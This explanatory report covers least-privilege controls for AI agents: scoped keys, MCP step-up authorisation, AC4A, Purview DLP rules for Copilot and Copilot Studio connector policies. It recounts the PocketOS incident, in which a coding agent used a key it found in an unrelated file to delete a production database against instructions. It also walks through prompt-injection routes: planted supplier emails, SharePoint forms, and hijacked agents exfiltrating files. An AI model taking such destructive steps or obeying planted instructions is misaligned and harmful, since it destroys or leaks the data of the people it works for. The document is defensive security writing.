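Supabase's documentation recommended read-only mode at the time. Willison agrees that this mode stops an agent from leaking data by writing it to the database, but he still sees an "enormous risk" in giving an agent read access. The agent might also have a web browser, or the developer might paste its answer somewhere public. Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode.

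Putting the key under row-level rules protects the secrets, but support staff have to see every customer's tickets, so the rules would still let a hijacked agent read them all. If the agent could also write, it could copy the tickets to the attacker. To prevent this, the key would have to cover only the ticket the agent is working on.

Supabase had tried to protect the agent by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands embedded in them. It had also experimented with models that flag dangerous content. It reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice is to connect agents only to development databases or anonymised copies, where a leak does little harm. It concedes that many people who build software with AI have only a live database.

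### A deletion with no attacker

PocketOS sells reservation software to car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database its customers depended on. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

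The agent searched for a key that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production data. One request deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and its customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

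The agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The instruction did not stop the deletion, but a key without permission to delete volumes would have.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower key was available. Crane wrote that every Railway key was "effectively root", with unlimited authority. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that a developer could limit a key to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging. This customer's key covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process made the broadest option the easiest to choose.

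These limits control where a key works. A staging key would have prevented the deletion, but if the domains belonged to the production system, changing them required a production key. For that task the developer needed a key limited to one kind of operation, and Abdelwahab does not describe any such fixed key. Railway's OAuth option has finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside applications that act for a user.

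The accident also shows that a limited key does not contain an agent if the developer leaves a more powerful key in a file the agent can read. The agent can then do any damage the second key permits. Railway's newer MCP server addresses this by having users sign in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may reach, so no key needs to be stored on the developer's disk.

Railway also made volume deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were through its website. The API had previously erased volumes immediately. This delay limits the damage from a mistake or an attack that destroys data, but it would not have helped in the GitHub or Supabase case, because a disclosure cannot be undone.

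### Why broad keys persist

Some services offer only full access or none. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs to add one event to a calendar. The user has to grant it access to the whole calendar interface, which also lets it read and change every other event. MCP servers can make this worse by offering very general tools. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the official server from Snowflake, a data company, has a tool that runs any database query. An agent allowed to use that tool to count orders can also use it to copy the payroll, unless the database applies its own limits.

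Even when narrow permissions exist, a developer has to predict what the agent will need. A key that is too narrow interrupts the work immediately with an error, and the easiest response is to grant more access. People seldom go back to remove that access, and it causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

### Requesting scopes step by step

The MCP specification's answer is to start with few permissions and add more as the work requires them. Suppose an agent needs to read files on a remote server and later wants to change one:

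1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it requires, such as permission to read files.
2. The user approves that scope in a browser, and the client receives a token.
3. The agent tries to change a file. The server refuses again and names the missing scope.
4. The client asks the user to approve a new token that covers both reading and writing, and then repeats the request.

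Under this procedure, called step-up authorisation, a developer doesn't have to foresee every need. It could also have interrupted the GitHub attack. If the first token had covered only the public repository, the agent's attempt to open a private one would have triggered a request for the owner's approval. An owner who had asked only about bug reports might have wondered why the agent needed private files, though one in the habit of choosing "Always Allow" might have approved the request.

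The protection also depends on how finely the service divides its scopes. A scope that covers all files permits the attack from the start. If the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the specification directs the client to request every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a general-purpose client seldom knows enough about a service to choose among the scopes. The published list should contain only basic permissions, but the same guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

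Permissions also accumulate. When the client requests a new token, it asks for the old scopes as well as the new one, so that earlier tasks keep working. An agent that changed one file in the morning may still be able to change files when it reads a malicious message in the afternoon. The user could start again with a token that has fewer scopes, but nothing in the procedure prompts them to.

Most of these provisions are recommendations, and software has been slow to adopt them. Engineers at WunderGraph, a software company, tried to build step-up authorisation with the protocol's official example client. They had assumed it was a solved problem, but concluded in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* that it "isn't yet". A Cursor user reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the editor offered no way to approve an extra scope during a session. The user had to log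 out and consent again, which gives people a reason to approve everything the first time.

### AC4A: permissions for part of a service

Sharma and Grossman, at the University of Washington, built AC4A to let users grant access to part of a service. A permission in AC4A combines an action with a resource, such as "read" with "October 2026". Each application arranges its resources in a hierarchy, such as years, months and days, so permission for October also covers 15 October. Reading, creating and writing are usually separate actions, and an agent can have permission to add an event but not to delete one.

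AC4A intercepts each call and determines which permissions it requires. It then subtracts those the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, an agent with permission to read October events might ask for events from 30 October to 2 November. Two days in November remain, so AC4A refuses the whole call. An application can safely overestimate what remains, because the error can cause an unnecessary refusal but never grants extra access.

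The same approach could separate the operations that Railway's key combined, so that a user could allow domain changes but not volume deletion, even within the production system. But AC4A can refuse only the calls that pass through it. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway with a key it had found, so AC4A could have blocked the request only if it also covered that route.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, similarly argues that a system should decide on each tool call separately and not rely on a broad credential granted at the start. It also notes that such checks leave open how to limit the combined effect of many individually permitted calls. A hijacked support agent that may read any one ticket could read all of them, one call at a time.

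Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. Ordinary keys do not restrict agents that use a web browser, but AC4A applies its permissions to them too. AC4A relies on each application to correctly identify which resources a call affects. Agents can also infer information they are not allowed to read. For example, an agent that may read only this week's calendar can infer next week's meetings if an event is marked "weekly".

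AC4A also relies on users to grant the right permissions. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a user asks an agent to find room for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting other events. AC4A blocks the deletion if the user has allowed the agent only to read the calendar and create events, but not if the user has also granted write access, perhaps so that the agent could move a meeting last week.

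## Data-loss rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and their failure in early 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, works under delegated access, so it can read whatever the person using it can read. No developer has to give it a key, but it takes over any excess access the employee already has, which is often a great deal. To keep some of that content away from Copilot, Microsoft offers data-loss prevention (DLP) rules in Purview, its set of tools for classifying and protecting data. (Microsoft also gives the name DLP to rules on connectors, which the next section covers.)

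### Old links and wide groups

On 1 December 2026, Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, posted a TikTok sketch in which an employee named Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February.

John (2026), in the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains why the sketch is close to reality. Copilot shows employees only what they have permission to see, but they often have permission through a site shared with the whole company, a public link, or a group whose membership nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls this problem oversharing and lists it among the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* cites a Gartner survey of IT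 leaders in which 40% of organisations had delayed Copilot by three months or more because of oversharing.

Oversharing is older than AI. A nosy employee could often have found the salary file by searching patiently, but the effort kept most people from trying. Michael Bargury, the technology chief of Zenity, which sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that permission systems were built on the assumption that enough friction would deter the curious. That assumption no longer holds because agents don't tire. The employee doesn't have to be curious either, since Brenda only asked about her goals.

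Bargury doubts that companies can solve the problem file by file. In remarks that People Matters also reports, he compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to "a game of Whac-a-Mole", because agents use people's computers and find data that nobody explicitly gave them. He advises companies to assume that agents will find sensitive data, and to focus on detecting this and reacting fast.

The arithmetic supports him on the first point, since spending one minute on each of the purchasing officer's 40,000 files would take an administrator almost 17 working weeks, for one employee. His remedy, which his company sells, is less convincing, because no reaction can undo the harm once Brenda has read that her job ends in February. DLP rules offer a middle course. An administrator writes one rule for a whole category of content and Copilot leaves out everything in that category, though someone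 still has to categorize the files.

### One file, four protections

Suppose the purchasing officer can open the SharePoint library that holds the restructuring plan, because an administrator gave a project group access three years ago and nobody revoked it. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) describes a similar case with board papers. Four mechanisms could protect the plan, and companies easily confuse them.

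A permission determines who can open the file. The officer has permission through the old group, so Copilot can also open the file when responding to the officer's requests.

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Highly Confidential", that stays with a file but does not restrict access on its own. Bertram warns administrators not to promise the legal department that Copilot can't read a library just because its files are labeled. Administrators have to check which rights the label grants and whether any DLP rule refers to it.

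A label can automatically encrypt a file so that only people with the right key can use it. The label also sets what each reader may do, and this protection stays with the file when it is moved. Copilot needs the right to view the content and the right to extract text from it. If the officer may only view the plan, they can read it on screen but can't copy from it, and Copilot can't summarise it.

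A DLP rule for Copilot bars the assistant from processing files with a given label. It doesn't change anyone's permissions, so the officer can still open the plan, copy it and send it to a friend.

| State of the restructuring plan | Officer can open it | Officer can copy its text | Copilot can summarise it for the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old group permission only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with a label that has no further effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
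| The same, with a label that encrypts and allows viewing only | Yes | No | No |
| The same, with a label and a DLP rule that names it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group removed from the library | No | No | No |

Removing the group is the correct way to apply least privilege, because the officer never needed the plan. The DLP rule is useful when the person needs the file but Copilot does not. Delegated access normally gives Copilot the same access as its user, and the rule gives it less.

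Another label setting stops Office programs from sending a file's content to Microsoft for analysis, which disables Copilot for that file inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. Microsoft warns that the content remains available to Copilot elsewhere, for example in Teams and in Copilot Chat. The DLP rule covers more places, but according to Bertram, a company with Microsoft's mid-level E3 licence and Copilot can't use it on labelled files without buying an add-on.

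### Checking what goes in

Traditional data-loss prevention (DLP) checks data as it leaves the organisation. If an employee emails a spreadsheet of card numbers to someone outside the company, the mail system detects the numbers and blocks the message. Before sending it, the employee can read and edit the spreadsheet freely.

Copilot's rules act earlier. To answer a question, Copilot searches the user's mail and files and adds relevant passages to the model's input, a step Microsoft calls grounding. A DLP rule removes certain items at this stage, so the model never receives their content.

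This timing matters if someone has hijacked the assistant. A check on the output has to recognise the data in whatever form the attacker asks for, and a language model can translate, abbreviate or encode text. No instruction can make the model reveal a file it has not received. But an input rule doesn't protect content the model already has, so companies need both input and output rules. They have to write them as separate policies, because selecting Copilot as a policy's location in Purview disables every other location, including email.

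Microsoft documents three of these rules in its guide for administrators, and added a fourth in 2026.

| The administrator's rule | What Purview checks | What Copilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude labelled items | The label on a file or email | Leaves the content out of its answer |
| Refuse sensitive prompts | The text the user types | Gives no answer |
| Keep sensitive prompts off the web | The text the user types | Answers from company data without a web search |
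| Exclude external email | The sender's domain | Leaves the email out of its answer |

### What the label rule misses

Copilot keeps a labelled file's content out of its answer but can still cite the file as a source. This is harmless for many documents, but a title like "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" reveals much of the secret. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with an email marked Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because the message was sensitive. Anyone with permission to open the email could learn from this reply that the project existed.

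The rule also has no effect on unlabelled files. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control for Copilot Cowork, an agent discussed in a later section. The control would also exclude unlabelled files and emails that Purview has already classified as sensitive. Microsoft estimates that it will be released in January 2027.

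The rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025, even if they are labeled. In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Microsoft checks the policy when the user opens the file. If the officer's manager labels the plan while the officer has it open, the rule takes effect the next time the officer opens it.

The rule also used to depend on where a file was stored. Office programs pass content to a Microsoft service called AugLoop, which looked up a file's label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address. A file on a laptop's own disk has no such address, so the rule could not check its label. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that Office programs would now pass the label directly to AugLoop, which extends the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored. Microsoft expected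 to complete this change by the end of June 2026, and existing policies did not need to be changed.

Copilot's behaviour has differed between programs before. In the 2025 preview, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot would refuse to summarise a labelled document in the chat window but would summarise it if the user asked from inside the document. An administrator who had tested only the chat window would have believed the file was safe. Microsoft has since extended the rule to the Office programs.

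### What the prompt rules miss

The two rules on prompts look for sensitive information types, which are definitions of data such as credit card, passport and social security numbers. Microsoft supplies more than 300 types, and a company can add its own. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025), most are patterns that describe how the data is written. If a user types a social security number and asks whose it is, Copilot declines to answer.

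Purview can also build an information type, called a fingerprint, from a sample document such as a tax form, and then recognise other copies of that form. Office 365 IT Pros tried to use a fingerprint in a Copilot rule, but Purview did not allow it.

DLP checks only the text that users type into a prompt. Microsoft's guide says that it can't scan the contents of files they upload there. Bertram lists these uploads among the places that the block on labelled files doesn't cover either. An officer who can't get a summary of the restructuring plan from SharePoint might therefore get one by uploading a copy to the chat. The officer is allowed to read the plan, so this gives no outsider direct access to it, but the company had decided that Copilot should not process it.

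These rules check what the user types and not what Copilot reads, which is their more serious limit against planted instructions. The officer's prompt, "Prepare the weekly supplier report", contains nothing sensitive, and the instruction to look for bank details is in the supplier's email. As Microsoft documents them, neither prompt rule would apply to that email or to a web search that Copilot made because of it. The rules protect against a different common problem, employees pasting customers' data into a chatbot.

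Changes to any of these policies can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. If a company discovers a planted email and writes a rule in response, a script could copy everything the officer can open before the rule takes effect. The rules work as precautions set up in advance. To stop an attack in progress, a company has to disable the account or the assistant.

### Agents that a company builds itself

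The rules apply to Copilot and its ready-made agents. How far they apply to a company's own agents depends on where the company builds them. In Microsoft's guide, the label and prompt rules cover "prebuilt agents". For the external-email rule, Microsoft (2026) also lists agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little programming, and publishes to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

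Microsoft (2026) announced separate DLP checks on the prompts that users submit to apps and agents in Microsoft Foundry, its platform for developers, with general release planned for June 2026. The checks cost extra based on usage and take effect only after one administrator connects Purview to Foundry and another writes a policy. Because they also apply to prompts, they share the weakness described above.

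If the purchasing department's developers built the supplier-report assistant themselves and connected it directly to Microsoft Graph, a policy for the Copilot location would not apply to it, because it would not be Copilot. The officer might then find the restructuring plan correctly excluded from Copilot Chat but quoted in the assistant's report. Removing the old group's access to the library would protect the plan in both.

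### Keeping outside email away from Copilot

The external-email rule limits who can plant instructions, whereas the rules based on labels and information types limit what an attacker could steal. Willison lists exposure to untrusted content among the conditions an attacker needs, and the external-email rule removes that exposure, at least for content that arrives by email.

Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) explains that once an administrator turns the rule on, Copilot no longer refers to emails from external domains, summarises them or uses them in its answers. Users still receive these emails and can read them. The rule is off by default. Microsoft released it as a preview in June 2026 and planned general release for July, but postponed that to January 2027 and then, in November 2026, to June 2027.

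Purview compares the sender's domain with the company's accepted domains, the ones it uses for its own mail. Asböck notes in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that it doesn't inspect the content. The rule is therefore much harder to evade than a detector for malicious text, because the wording of the body can't change the result. However, it also treats a long-standing supplier the same as an unknown sender.

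Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the preview with a message from Google about payments. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The rule applied to old messages as well as new ones, so the same question could get a different answer the day after an administrator switched the rule on. Asböck found that Copilot tells users when it has restricted information, which should reduce the confusion. The rule may also cause problems for large groups, because it treats mail from a sister company as external even when the group has linked its Microsoft 365 environments as one organisation.

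The rule protects the supplier report considerably, because it stops Copilot from reading any of the 200 malicious emails. The earlier estimate of a 63% chance of a successful attack assumed that Copilot reads them all. The rule also blocks the week's supplier emails, which the report needs. Copilot can still summarise the price lists and delivery records in the 12 files, but it can't mention a supplier's Wednesday email announcing a strike.

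The officer will probably look for a way around this. A colleague might forward the important messages, which would presumably count as internal because the rule checks only the sender's domain. If 10 of the 200 malicious emails reached Copilot this way, the chance of at least one success would be about 5% on the same assumptions. That is far below 63%, but it depends entirely on what staff choose to forward. Someone might also save a supplier's price list, along with any instructions hidden in it, to SharePoint, which Copilot still treats as a trusted source.

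A company can instead apply the rule only to some employees. Office 365 IT Pros suggests executives, whom attackers are likely to target, and recommends selecting them with an administrative unit, which groups accounts. Microsoft's guide says that Copilot policies don't support administrative units, but Asböck shows that an administrator can choose the users when creating the policy. In the example, exempting the purchasing officer would save the report but leave it exposed to the attacker.

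| Rules that apply to the officer | Planted email reaches Copilot | What the instructions could get at | The weekly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | The restructuring plan, rivals' prices and the officer's other files | Complete |
| Label rule | Yes | Rivals' prices and every other file without an excluded label | Complete |
| External-email rule | Only if someone forwards or saves it | The same as with no rule, if it gets through | Lacks the suppliers' emails |
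| Both | Only if someone forwards or saves it | Files without an excluded label, if it gets through | Lacks the suppliers' emails |

The label rule leaves the rivals' prices exposed because Copilot needs them to write the Friday report. If the company put an excluded label on the 12 files, the attacker couldn't reach them through Copilot, but Copilot couldn't write the report either. A label marks how sensitive a file is, and can't restrict Copilot to using the file only for that report.

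### What Copilot summarised in January 2026

In early 2026 the label rule failed without any attacker, in an incident Microsoft tracked as CW1226324. Copilot Chat summarised emails marked confidential for users whose companies had a DLP policy to prevent that. According to the advisory quoted by Office 365 IT Pros, a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders appeared to be unaffected, though TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that a sent message often contains the incoming messages it replies to.

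| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem |
| 3 February | Date of Microsoft's service advisory |
| 10 February | Microsoft says that a fix is rolling out |
| 18 February | BleepingComputer, a technology news site, makes the incident public |
| 20 February | Microsoft says that the fix has reached most affected environments |

Several accounts describe a four-week exposure, from 21 January to 18 February, but its actual length is uncertain. Customers complained on 21 January, but TechInformed notes that the public incident records don't show when the defect appeared, so it could be much older. The press found out on 18 February, and some companies already had the fix by then. Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations or emails the bug affected. Copilot had about 15 million paid seats at the time.

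Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the organisations that logged the problem. A notice appeared on an NHS England support dashboard, according to a BBC report cited in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026). The NHS told the BBC that the drafts and sent emails had stayed accessible only to their authors and that the incident had not exposed patient data.

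Microsoft took the same position. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "This did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." The spokesperson added that access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but that Copilot had not behaved as intended, because it is designed to exclude protected content.

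Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, calls the statement "technically true" but irrelevant. The issue was whether the AI was authorized to process the emails, and under the companies' policies it was not. Freestone works for Kiteworks, which sells separate controls for AI, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A DLP rule for Copilot matters only for content the user is allowed to see, because permissions already keep Copilot away from everything else. If the user's authority were enough to let Copilot process that content, the rule would have no purpose.

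Office 365 IT Pros concedes that drafts may matter less, since nobody else has received them, but concludes that "a policy is a policy". The practical harm was probably small in most cases. A lawyer who asks Copilot about a client and sees a passage from their own confidential memo learns nothing new, but they might paste it into a message to someone else, which is the kind of slip the policy was meant to prevent.

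The bug could have done more harm in combination with a planted email. In January 2026 companies did not yet have the external-email rule, so Copilot could read a stranger's message in the inbox and, because of the bug, confidential messages in Sent Items during the same session. The label rule should have stopped it from reading both. No account of the incident describes an outsider receiving data this way, but companies that relied on labels to contain a hijacked Copilot had less protection than they believed.

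### A check inside the assistant's own pipeline

Ordinary software outside the model enforced the label rule, as the containment argument requires. The rule failed because two routes to the data bypassed it. The model worked as intended, summarising the text that the software gave it.

According to VentureBeat, one component of Copilot retrieves content, another decides which of it the model may see, and the model then writes the answer. All three run on Microsoft's servers. A company's own security products watch for suspicious programs on its computers or suspicious traffic on its network, and the bug produced neither. The company could see that its policy was switched on, but it had no independent way to check whether Copilot followed it.

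Customers could, however, see Copilot's answers, which is how the incident came to light. VentureBeat recommends that companies put labelled test messages in controlled folders every month and ask Copilot about them. Office 365 IT Pros thinks Microsoft should have done this itself, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items. A test that used only the inbox would have passed throughout the incident, so a useful test has to cover every place Copilot draws content from.

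Freestone recommends a control on a separate layer from the AI platform, so that one defect can't disable everything. VentureBeat and Office 365 IT Pros both recommend Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery, which removes whole SharePoint sites from Copilot's view. This adds a second barrier for files, and VentureBeat argues that it would hold against either a bug or a planted instruction. But it works only on SharePoint sites, and the bug concerned mail folders, so it would not have kept any of these emails from Copilot. Microsoft's software also enforces it, which makes it less independent than the two publications imply.

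Encryption comes closer to what Freestone asks for. If a label encrypts the restructuring plan and the officer has no right to extract text, Bertram reports that Copilot can't summarise the file anywhere, even in places that DLP rules don't cover. This protection doesn't depend on Copilot checking the label and skipping the file. With Double Key Encryption, the company holds one of the two keys, so even Microsoft can't open the content alone. But the company has to run its own key service, and people can't use Copilot on the protected files. Few companies would accept this for 40,000 files, but many could for the restructuring plan.

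Conditional Access also runs on Microsoft's platform, but with it, the service that holds the data rejects requests without a token. In the Copilot incident, the assistant already had valid access to the emails, and a filter was supposed to keep it from using them. When the filter missed a folder, no other control blocked the request.

### A paraphrase of the restructuring plan

A data-loss check that runs as designed can still miss sensitive content it doesn't recognise. Suppose the head of human resources needs Copilot's help with a restructuring plan, so the company exempts their account from the label rule. The plan says that the Leeds warehouse will close on 28 February and lists 14 employees with their passport numbers. Copilot's summary says that the northern site will shut at the end of winter and about a dozen people will lose their jobs. This reveals the plan but omits the passport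 numbers that a check could recognise.

This summary reveals the secret, but it contains no passport number and no distinctive phrase from the original. The table shows the information as it passes through five forms.

| Form of the information | Contains a pattern Purview could match | Has the plan's label |
|---|---|---|
| The plan itself | Yes | Yes |
| A paragraph with passport numbers, pasted into a prompt | Yes | No |
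| Copilot's summary, retyped in an email by hand | No | No |
| A Word report that Copilot generates from the plan | No | Yes |
| The same report, retold in a colleague's own notes | No | No |

Pattern matching works well on data with a fixed form, which is why the standard information types are mostly numbers. It can't detect a fact once someone rewords it. A company could define its own type for "Leeds" or for the project's code name, but the summary above contains neither.

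Labels work better when the software keeps track of its sources. In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) had Copilot turn a Highly Confidential conversation about an invented acquisition into a Word report, and the report was labelled Highly Confidential without anyone setting the label by hand. Since 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generates have taken the highest label found in the data it used, as Copilot in Word had already done since early 2024. Kusenberg calls this classification by provenance, because the label comes from the source of the information rather than from a new judgement about the text.

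The inherited label makes the DLP rule apply to the generated report, so if a colleague subject to the rule later asks Copilot about warehouse closures, Copilot will leave the report out of its answer. The label can also make a harmless document look sensitive. If the company's rule excludes only Highly Confidential files, and one of the 12 supplier files is marked Confidential, the whole weekly report becomes Confidential because of one price.

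A label does not follow information that a person retypes. Suppose the head of human resources reads the summary and types two sentences about it in a new email to a manager. Nothing connects the email to the plan, so it has no label unless the sender chooses one. The manager's Copilot can use the email the next morning, and if the manager forwards it to a large group, Copilot can use it for everyone in that group. Brenda could then learn of her dismissal from Copilot without Copilot reading the restructuring plan, which would still be labelled and excluded.

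A manipulated assistant could also deliberately produce an unlabeled summary, by writing it somewhere that doesn't preserve labels. To prevent this, the software around the model would have to label everything derived from the plan and check that label before each action, including sending a message. A later section examines experimental systems that do this.

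## Connector policies in Copilot Studio: limiting what an agent can automate

Purview's data-loss rules recognise sensitive content and keep Copilot from processing it. Microsoft also uses the name "data-loss prevention" for separate rules in Power Platform, its family of tools for building apps and automations with little programming. Microsoft's *Configure data loss prevention policies for Power Platform* explains that these rules restrict which services may exchange data. They do not examine the data's content. For example, an administrator can use them to prevent any agent from both reading company files and calling outside web addresses.

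The rules, which Microsoft now usually calls data policies, apply to agents because Copilot Studio is part of Power Platform.

### What employees build agents from

Suppose the purchasing officer builds the supplier-report assistant in Copilot Studio instead of asking the company's developers for it. The officer describes the job in ordinary language and then picks the parts:

- Connectors link the agent to services such as SharePoint, Outlook or Salesforce. Each offers actions, such as sending an email, that the agent can use as tools. Microsoft advertises thousands of ready-made connectors.
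- Knowledge sources are collections that the agent searches for answers, such as a SharePoint library or a public website.
- Event triggers start the agent when something happens, such as the arrival of an email, with no person present.
- Channels are the places where people talk to the agent, such as Teams or a web page.

When the officer first uses a connector, they sign in to the service, and Power Platform saves the credential. By default, everyone who builds agents can use every connector, according to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*.

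This freedom is riskier with agents than with ordinary apps. Nakhaei (2026), in *ACP, Agents and the Move Toward Capability-Level Governance*, gives the example of a connector with 30 operations used for a job that needs only two: retrieving a customer and listing the customer's orders. In an ordinary app, a developer decides in advance which operations run. A Copilot Studio agent can choose among its tools while it works, so an unneeded tool that deletes customers is available to anyone who hijacks the agent.

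Limiting which connectors an agent can use also helps if a criminal takes over an employee's account and uses it to build an agent that steals data. Many companies have a person review agents before publication, but a reviewer can overlook a dangerous connector. If an administrator has blocked that connector, nobody can build an agent with it.

### Business, Non-business and Blocked

A data policy puts each connector in one of three groups. No agent may use a Blocked connector. An agent may use Business connectors or Non-business connectors, but it may not combine the two. In the example from Microsoft's *Connector classification*, an administrator puts SharePoint and Salesforce in Business and Gmail in Non-business. An employee can then build something that moves data between SharePoint and Salesforce, but nothing that uses both SharePoint and Gmail.

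The policy uses the group names only to keep the groups separate. Classifying a connector as "Business" doesn't make it safer or limit what it can do.

A policy can cover the whole organisation or selected environments, which are separate workspaces where staff build and run apps and agents. Microsoft has enforced data policies on Copilot Studio agents for all customers since early 2025, and has ended the exemptions that some agents had. If an agent breaks a policy, Copilot Studio disables the Publish button and offers a file listing each violation.

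Administrators can also change a policy after employees have published their agents. According to Microsoft's *Data policies*, Power Platform then passes the new policy to every environment, checks the agents there and suspends those that violate it. If the policy blocks a whole connector, Power Platform also disables the saved credentials for it. This usually takes less than an hour, but it can take 24 hours in the largest organisations.

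A planted email can't add a connector to the agent or move a connector to another group, and Copilot Studio checks the combination of connectors before the agent reads any mail.

### SharePoint with a web address, and SharePoint with Outlook

Suppose the officer wants the assistant to look up deliveries on a haulier's website as well as read the company's files. The assistant needs the SharePoint connector for the files and the HTTP connector, which can send a request to any web address, for the website. If SharePoint is in Business and HTTP is in Non-business, Copilot Studio won't publish the assistant.

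Without this restriction, an agent with both connectors could read a rival supplier's contract and put the text in a request to an attacker's server. The officer can still build one agent that reads files and another that calls websites, but neither can do both.

If the lookup is worth having, the administrator can put the HTTP connector in the Business group and use endpoint filtering to limit it to listed addresses. If the list contains only the haulier's address, a hijacked assistant could send a contract to the haulier but not to the attacker.

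The separation is easy to set up incorrectly. A new policy puts all connectors in Non-business, so it separates nothing until the administrator moves some of them. SharePoint also appears under two names, one as a connector for tools and one as a knowledge source. If the administrator moves only the first to Business, the officer can still add the same library as a knowledge source and combine it with HTTP, because both are still in Non-business.

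Custom connectors, which employees create for services that Microsoft doesn't cover, leave a larger gap. An organisation-wide policy sorts them by web address, and by default it applies "Ignore" to addresses that match no rule. Unless another policy classifies such a connector, an employee can combine it with connectors from either group. An administrator could therefore block the combination of SharePoint and HTTP but still allow SharePoint to be combined with a custom connector to an unknown server. To prevent this, the administrator has to change the default to "Blocked" and list the approved addresses.

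The supplier report needs SharePoint for the price lists and Outlook for the week's emails. Most companies would classify both as Business, so the policy allows the combination. But Outlook can also send mail outside the company, so the planted instructions can tell the assistant to open a contract in SharePoint and email it to an outside address, using only connectors that the policy allows together.

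Putting Outlook in Non-business would prevent the theft, but also the report. The administrator can't block Outlook with a data policy either, because Microsoft exempts connectors it considers essential to Office, including Outlook, SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive. Most companies keep their documents and correspondence in these services.

An attacker may not need email to reach the agent. CSO, a security news site, reported on "ShareLeak", a flaw that Capsule Security found in how Copilot Studio agents handled SharePoint forms. An attacker could type instructions into a form, and the agent could follow them and send data to the attacker's server. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), a record of the flaw, gives it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and lists no account requirement for the attacker and no exploitation. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. Separating Business from Non-business connectors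 would not have kept the planted instructions away from the company's data, because they arrived through SharePoint, which a company would normally put in Business.

### Agents that start without a person

The assistant reads the supplier's email only when the officer asks for the report, unless an event trigger on incoming mail lets the email start the assistant. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the event produces a payload, a bundle of information about what happened, which reaches the agent through a connector. Microsoft also lists new documents and changes to a table as events that can start an agent.

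A trigger lets an outsider control when and how often the agent runs. An attacker who sends 200 emails on a Saturday night gets 200 attempts before anyone returns to work, and can vary the wording each time. Triggered runs can also add to the company's bill, even if every attack fails.

The agent also runs with its author's access, which is another instance of Hardy's confused deputy problem. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* says Copilot Studio warns authors about this access before publication, and a Microsoft training course says the agent acts "as you" even when other people use it. If the officer shares the assistant with a warehouse clerk, the clerk may be able to use it to get data that only the officer can open. An outsider's email that triggers the assistant also makes it act with the officer's permissions, without the officer's knowledge.

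Microsoft's *Data policy example* gives data theft and unwanted usage as reasons to prohibit triggers. To do this, an administrator blocks the "Microsoft Copilot Studio" connector. Anyone who then tries to add a trigger sees an error and a suggestion to contact an administrator. The block also stops automated agent evaluations that use a signed-in account.

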